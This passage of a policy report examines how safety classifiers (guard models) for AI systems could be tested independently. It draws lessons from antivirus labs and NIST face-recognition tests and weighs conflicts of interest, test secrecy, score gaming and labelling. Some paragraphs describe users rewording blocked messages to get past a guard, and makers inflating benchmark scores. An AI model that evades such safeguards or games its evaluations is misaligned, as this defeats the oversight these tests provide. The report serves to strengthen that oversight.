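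They can use their remaining 1,200 labels to estimate it. If both guards flagged the same 700 messages, and 90 of the 200 that the pair label are harmful, the 700 would contain an estimated 315 harmful messages. Guard A would then have caught about 425 in total, and the two guards together about 465. The pair then label 1,000 of the 48,400 messages that both guards passed and find nothing harmful. Up to 0.3% of those 48,400 could still be harmful at 95% confidence, or about 145 messages missed by both guards. Guard A's recall could therefore be between about 70% and 91%.

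That range is too wide for a product where a miss could lead to a death, but it may be acceptable for a hobby forum. The check is even less informative about rare harms. If self-harm were as rare as in OpenAI's prompts, the 50,000 messages would include about 20 cases, too few to tell a good guard from a mediocre one. The pair would have to look for more cases in older traffic or write their own.

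The check also can't show how well a guard will work against people who are trying to get around it. Last month's messages were sent before the guard was in place, so most users had no reason to look for ways past it. Once it starts blocking requests, some users will reword theirs until one gets through. The developers can get an early idea of how easy this is by spending an afternoon rewording messages that the guard caught and counting the attempts it takes to get each one through.

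A product that hasn't launched has no traffic to sample. Its developers can borrow messages from a similar service or write their own, then repeat the check on real messages in the first month after launch. The results will probably change, because real users will send things that nobody on the team thought of.

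## Who could run independent tests, and would adopters use the results?

Two people can compare two guards in a week, but they can't measure rare harms that way, and every other company that installs a guard has to repeat the work. A shared test would let companies divide the work. Two other industries have had shared tests for years. Their tests differ in who pays, who picks the test data, who may publish the results and what happens to a product that does badly.

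### Antivirus testing

Users of antivirus programs, like users of guard models, seldom notice what the program misses, so specialist labs test antivirus programs. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab, states in *Funding* that vendors pay nothing to enter its public test series. They can pay for advice after a test and for the right to use the lab's logos. The lab also receives money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol, universities and clients who commission tests, which it labels as commissioned. The certification body TÜV Austria audits the lab every year.

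This leaves a conflict of interest, because a vendor with a bad result has little reason to pay for a logo. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* denies that fees affect results, as any lab would, and adds that all major testers charge for such services. Several labs test the same products, which is better protection because one lab's favouritism would show up as a disagreement with the others.

The lab chooses both the products and the data. AV-Comparatives' *FAQ* says the lab usually tests 15 to 20 of the several hundred products on the market, chosen partly by market share and readers' requests. This is a sensible use of popularity, because it helps the lab choose what to test first without replacing the test results. If safety classifiers were chosen the same way, Falconsai's image filter would have been among the first to get an outside test.

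In its main test, AV-Comparatives collects new malware from sources such as honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks). It runs each sample against all the products at once, usually within minutes of finding it, so no vendor gets extra time to prepare. Consumer products run at their default settings because surveys show that most home users never change them.

Vendors and labs have also written common rules through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a lab to send out its test plan at least five business days before the test starts. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the lab can refuse. Vendors who sign up as participants must disclose conflicts of interest and any difference between the product they submit and the one customers get. In return, they can check how the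 lab configured their product and publish comments on the results.

Vendors had a lot of influence over these rules. Of the 15 people in the group responsible for the 2019 version, ten worked for companies that sell security products and two for test labs. The standard also covers only the fairness of the process, and it includes a warning that it doesn't assure accurate results.

Even so, vendors can't block a test. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight vendors in a test that the lab MRG Effitas published in August 2026. Only two had signed up as participants, but the lab also tested the other six, including Microsoft. AMTSO confirmed that the test followed the current version of the standard.

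Labs are often lenient after a failure. Under Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a certified product can fail one test and keep its certificate if it passes the next, so a product that alternately failed and passed could apparently stay certified. Virus Bulletin also sells private tests whose results go only to the vendor. The Polish lab AVLab offers a trial period with unpublished results to vendors who fear a low score. Private testing gives vendors a chance to fix their products, but it also means published scores come disproportionately from products that were likely to do well.

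### Face recognition tests at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs its tests with public money and has nothing to sell to the developers it ranks. Developers send NIST a working program, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. In a 2019 report, NIST used 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people as its main dataset and published the accuracy results beside each developer's name.

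NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) was free and open to developers anywhere who signed an agreement. The main FRTE tests run continuously, and in most of them NIST accepts one new submission from each developer every four months. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a March 2026 edition with two new developers and half a dozen returning ones.

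NIST reports error rates instead of a pass or fail. A developer with a poor result stays low in a public ranking until it submits a better algorithm. The tests are also large enough to allow comparisons that no adopter could make alone. For instance, NIST used more than 18 million images to measure how error rates differed between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms.

Safety classifiers would be harder to test this way. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas the right label for a message depends on a policy. Faces also change slowly, so NIST can use the same photographs for years, while people trying to evade a filter keep changing their wording. A good test of classifiers would probably combine NIST's funding and secrecy with the antivirus labs' supply of new samples.

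### Who tests safety classifiers now

Artificial Analysis says that guard models have no common standard for evaluation. The closest thing to a public test is GuardBench, which tests the classifiers themselves. According to IBM Research, its creators work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has no guard model to promote. But GuardBench's ranking is out of date. The newest Granite Guardian on it is version 3.2, and IBM had reached version 4.1 by April 2026.

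Most of the better-known organisations test chat models or build tools:

- **MLCommons** is an industry consortium whose members include Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades chatbots on their answers to hazardous prompts. Safety classifiers serve as the judges in this kind of test. An early version, which Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, used Llama Guard, so any harmful answer that Llama Guard missed made a chatbot look safer.
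- **ROOST** is a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with support from technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. It builds and shares free safety tools, and worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. It is close to the people who install classifiers, but would need separate funding to test its backers' models credibly.
- **Government AI institutes** concentrate on the most capable chat models. The UK's AI Security Institute also tries to get past the safeguards of leading chatbots, which can include classifiers. These are usually a company's private classifiers and not the ones on a model hub. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, which therefore has both AI evaluators and long experience of secret test data.

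A company could attach a guard to a chatbot and submit the pair to a chatbot test. The result would not show what the guard contributed, because a cautious chatbot can refuse a harmful request that the guard let through.

Companies that make or sell guards provide some of the missing tests. White Circle, for example, released *CircleGuardBench* together with two of its own guard models and announced that these models beat ShieldGemma and OpenAI's tools on every key measure.

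| Test | Who pays | Who picks the data | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, public series | Vendors buying services, public bodies, clients | The lab | The vendor can pay for feedback |
| NIST face recognition | US government | NIST | The developer can try again after four months |
| GuardBench | European Commission | Its researchers, mostly from existing datasets | A low place in the ranking |
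| Artificial Analysis | In partnership with NVIDIA | Artificial Analysis, from public datasets | A low place in the charts |
| CircleGuardBench | White Circle | White Circle | A low place in the ranking |

In all five cases the organisation that runs the test also publishes the results.

The antivirus labs' business model may not work for guard models. A logo is worth money to a company that sells antivirus subscriptions, but most guard models are free to download. Some makers earn money from related cloud services and might pay for a logo, but a university or a small non-profit probably wouldn't. Public funding or contributions from large adopters look more promising.

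### Makers, sponsors and the owner of the hub

A test's designer can favour a product without falsifying anything. White Circle's score multiplies a guard's accuracy measures and reduces the result for slowness. A perfectly accurate guard that exceeds the time limit can score at most 0.7. If there were two accuracy measures, a very fast guard that scored 0.85 on both would get 0.72 and rank higher. That weighting suits a live chat service, but it would be wrong for a company that checks stored documents overnight. White Circle also had three chat models judge each response and dropped those they disagreed on, which probably removed many of the borderline cases that separate good guards from mediocre ones.

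Artificial Analysis makes no guard models, but its partner for the comparison, NVIDIA, made four of the models tested. Artificial Analysis published every prompt it used, so anyone can repeat the test, but its choices still mattered. For models that need a written policy, it wrote one broad policy for each type and used it on all three datasets, so Google's ShieldGemma had to apply a broader guideline than the four categories it was built for. NVIDIA's guards ran with their own documented prompts or formats. This is a reasonable way to run each model as its maker intends, and nothing suggests that NVIDIA asked for it. But readers can't tell whether Artificial Analysis would have made different choices with another partner.

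NVIDIA may soon have a bigger conflict of interest. On 3 September 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the company "has agreed to acquire" the hub for about $12.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance. The US Justice Department is asking whether NVIDIA could use the hub to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

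If the deal closes, a maker of guard models will control the site where developers compare its guards with its competitors'. The company will set the trending formula, the rules for counting downloads and the order of search results, and it will own the internal logs that researchers need to remove repeat downloads. The GuardBench ranking, which has two of NVIDIA's guards in its top ten, also runs on Hugging Face.

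Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need NVIDIA's chips to use it. The announcement mentions improving "model evaluation" but includes no commitment on how the hub will rank models. NVIDIA has a reason to be fair, because developers could move to another hub if they stopped trusting this one. But a small change in search order is hard for them to detect from outside. NVIDIA could reduce this problem by publishing the trending formula, letting outside researchers audit the logs and leaving any safety ratings to an organisation it doesn't fund.

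### Secret or open test data

NIST keeps its main photographs secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. That would be a serious problem in tests of safety classifiers, where the labels are often the weakest part. The 14-guard comparison by Harsh and colleagues would have been much harder to assess if it hadn't reported where its labels came from and how many texts were near the cut-off.

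GuardBench has the opposite problem. Anyone can inspect its public datasets, but any maker can also train on them.

A tester could do some of both by publishing its policy, its labelling instructions and a random tenth of the items, and keeping the rest secret. It could also pay an outside auditor to relabel a sample of the secret items. AMTSO recommends that antivirus labs use only samples they can later give vendors to check, or for which they can provide adequate evidence. The tester could likewise send a guard's maker the items its model got wrong, provided the tester then retired those items.

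A tester can download an open classifier and run it on a computer with no internet connection, so the maker never sees the test items. With a hosted moderation service, the tester has to send every item to the company, which could save them.

The test items must also never have appeared online. NIST (2020) warns that one of its datasets isn't truly secret because the images came from the web. A test made from public forum posts would have the same flaw, even if the tester kept the file secret. Private traffic from companies that run chatbots would be better, though the companies would need to remove personal details and might prefer not to reveal what their users write. Even then, a tool's maker could train on similar material.

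### When a score becomes a target

Once people choose products by a score, makers try to raise the score, which makes it a worse guide to the quality it was meant to measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

Antivirus vendors have had decades to find ways of raising their test scores. AMTSO's standard lists some that vendors must disclose or may not use, including features that work only during tests and features that respond to file or folder names testers are known to use. Another is the "golden sample", a version of the product that a vendor prepares for the test and doesn't sell. This is difficult to do with open classifiers, because a tester can download the same file as everyone else. A vendor can also raise its score without deception by making a product that blocks every unfamiliar file. Such a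 product will catch nearly all new malware, so AV-Comparatives also counts how many clean files each product blocks.

Makers can also raise their published scores by testing many versions and reporting only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a guard, each with a true recall of 80%, on 250 harmful items. The standard error for each is about 2.5 percentage points, so if the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average. NIST's four-month rule limits each developer to about three attempts a year, and the best of three would average about 82%.

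Chat models have already had this problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4.

One remedy is rotation, in which the tester replaces some or all of the items in every round. Antivirus labs take this furthest. Under an AVLab test plan hosted by AMTSO (2026), the lab's system downloads new malware addresses several times a day. Rotation makes scores harder to compare between rounds, since a guard's recall might rise only because the new items are easier. The tester can address this by also running the old guards on the new items, which takes little work when the models are free to download.

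The other remedy is delayed release. The tester publishes the items after it has stopped using them, so outsiders can check the labels a year late. To prove that it hasn't altered the items since the start, it can publish a hash of the file at that point, which is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If outsiders then find many wrong labels, the tester can correct the old scores and improve the next round.

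### Would a score change anyone's choice?

No study has examined whether test results change which safety classifier people install, so the evidence comes from other products.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between internet-connected devices that differed in price, features and security label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better features.

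But these purchases were hypothetical, and effects can be much smaller in real shops. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, put 1.9 million nutrition labels on products in 60 supermarkets. The effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The best label, Nutri-Score, raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14% but did not change purchases of the others.

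If the effect of labels on classifiers shrank as much, a ten-point effect in a choice experiment would be about 0.6 points on a real hub. Detecting that would take more than 100,000 developers in each group, which only a hub could manage. The effect could shrink much less, though, because developers choosing software for work may pay more attention than shoppers choosing food.

Some security indicators have had no visible effect. When Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues removed the signs of an encrypted connection from a banking website in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), none of the participants withheld their passwords. An absent sign is easy to overlook, so a hub should mark untested classifiers as "not tested" rather than leave the field blank.

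When adopters see a rating also matters. In *Timing Is Everything?*, Egelman, Tsai and colleagues (2009) varied when online shoppers saw a website's privacy rating and found that the timing significantly affected how much extra they would pay for privacy. A rating in a hub's search results would reach developers while they are still comparing tools, whereas one at the bottom of a model card would reach only those who had already opened the page.

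Software developers already see badges on code repositories. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) studied 294,941 JavaScript packages and found that badges for things like test coverage and up-to-date dependencies were mostly reliable signs of good practice. This supports badges that depend on a measurement, but it doesn't show that developers choose better packages because of them. The improvements associated with a badge also did not always last.

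Many developers may not look for test results. Few of the developers whom Groeber and colleagues interviewed mentioned audits or certifications, and hospitals kept using Epic's old sepsis model for years after a published test showed that it performed poorly. A hub could make developers who never read a score more likely to pick a recently tested guard by listing such guards first by default, since the Music Lab experiments suggest that position affects choice. Large customers could also require a test result before they buy a product that contains a guard.

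### Objections to a shared test

Cost is the most obvious objection. At a prevalence of 1%, measuring recall to within 5 percentage points takes about 410 hours of labelling. At $30 an hour, each round would cost $12,300, excluding the salaries of the people who run the test. That is a lot for one small company but little for a public agency, and 1,000 adopters sharing the cost would pay about $12 each. Measuring rarer harms would cost more.

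Makers also release new versions often, and a score for last year's guard may not apply to this year's. Llama Guard went through four versions between December 2023 and April 2025, roughly one every five months, so a test every three months would have kept up. Labelling takes most of the time, but the tester can reuse the labels for every new guard in a round. A guard that needs a tenth of a second per message can get through 24,600 messages in about 41 minutes.

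Differences in local policy are a harder problem. AV-Comparatives declines to name a best product because users' needs differ, and the needs of companies that install guards probably differ more. A shared test could avoid a single definition of "unsafe" by labelling each message for specific features, such as swearing, threats, consensual sex between adults or instructions for making weapons. An adopter would tick the features its policy forbids, and the site would calculate each guard's recall and false positive rate for that policy. This works less well for guards that follow a written policy, because the tester would have to run them again for each combination of features. A shared test also can't reproduce an adopter's own traffic, so adopters would still need to test the two or three best candidates locally.

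A pass mark could do harm if adopters treated it as proof of safety. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal was easy to get and most attractive to sites that needed to look respectable. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that their labels created a false sense of security, but their participants did not have to use the devices afterwards.

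A strict test would avoid TRUSTe's mistake, but a guard that barely passes would still carry the same badge as one that does far better. The badge would also stay on the page after the maker changed the model or users found new ways past it. Adopters would learn more from the two error rates, published with their margins of error, the model version and the test date. The hub could automatically remove these figures when the maker uploads a new version, and show "not tested" until the next round.
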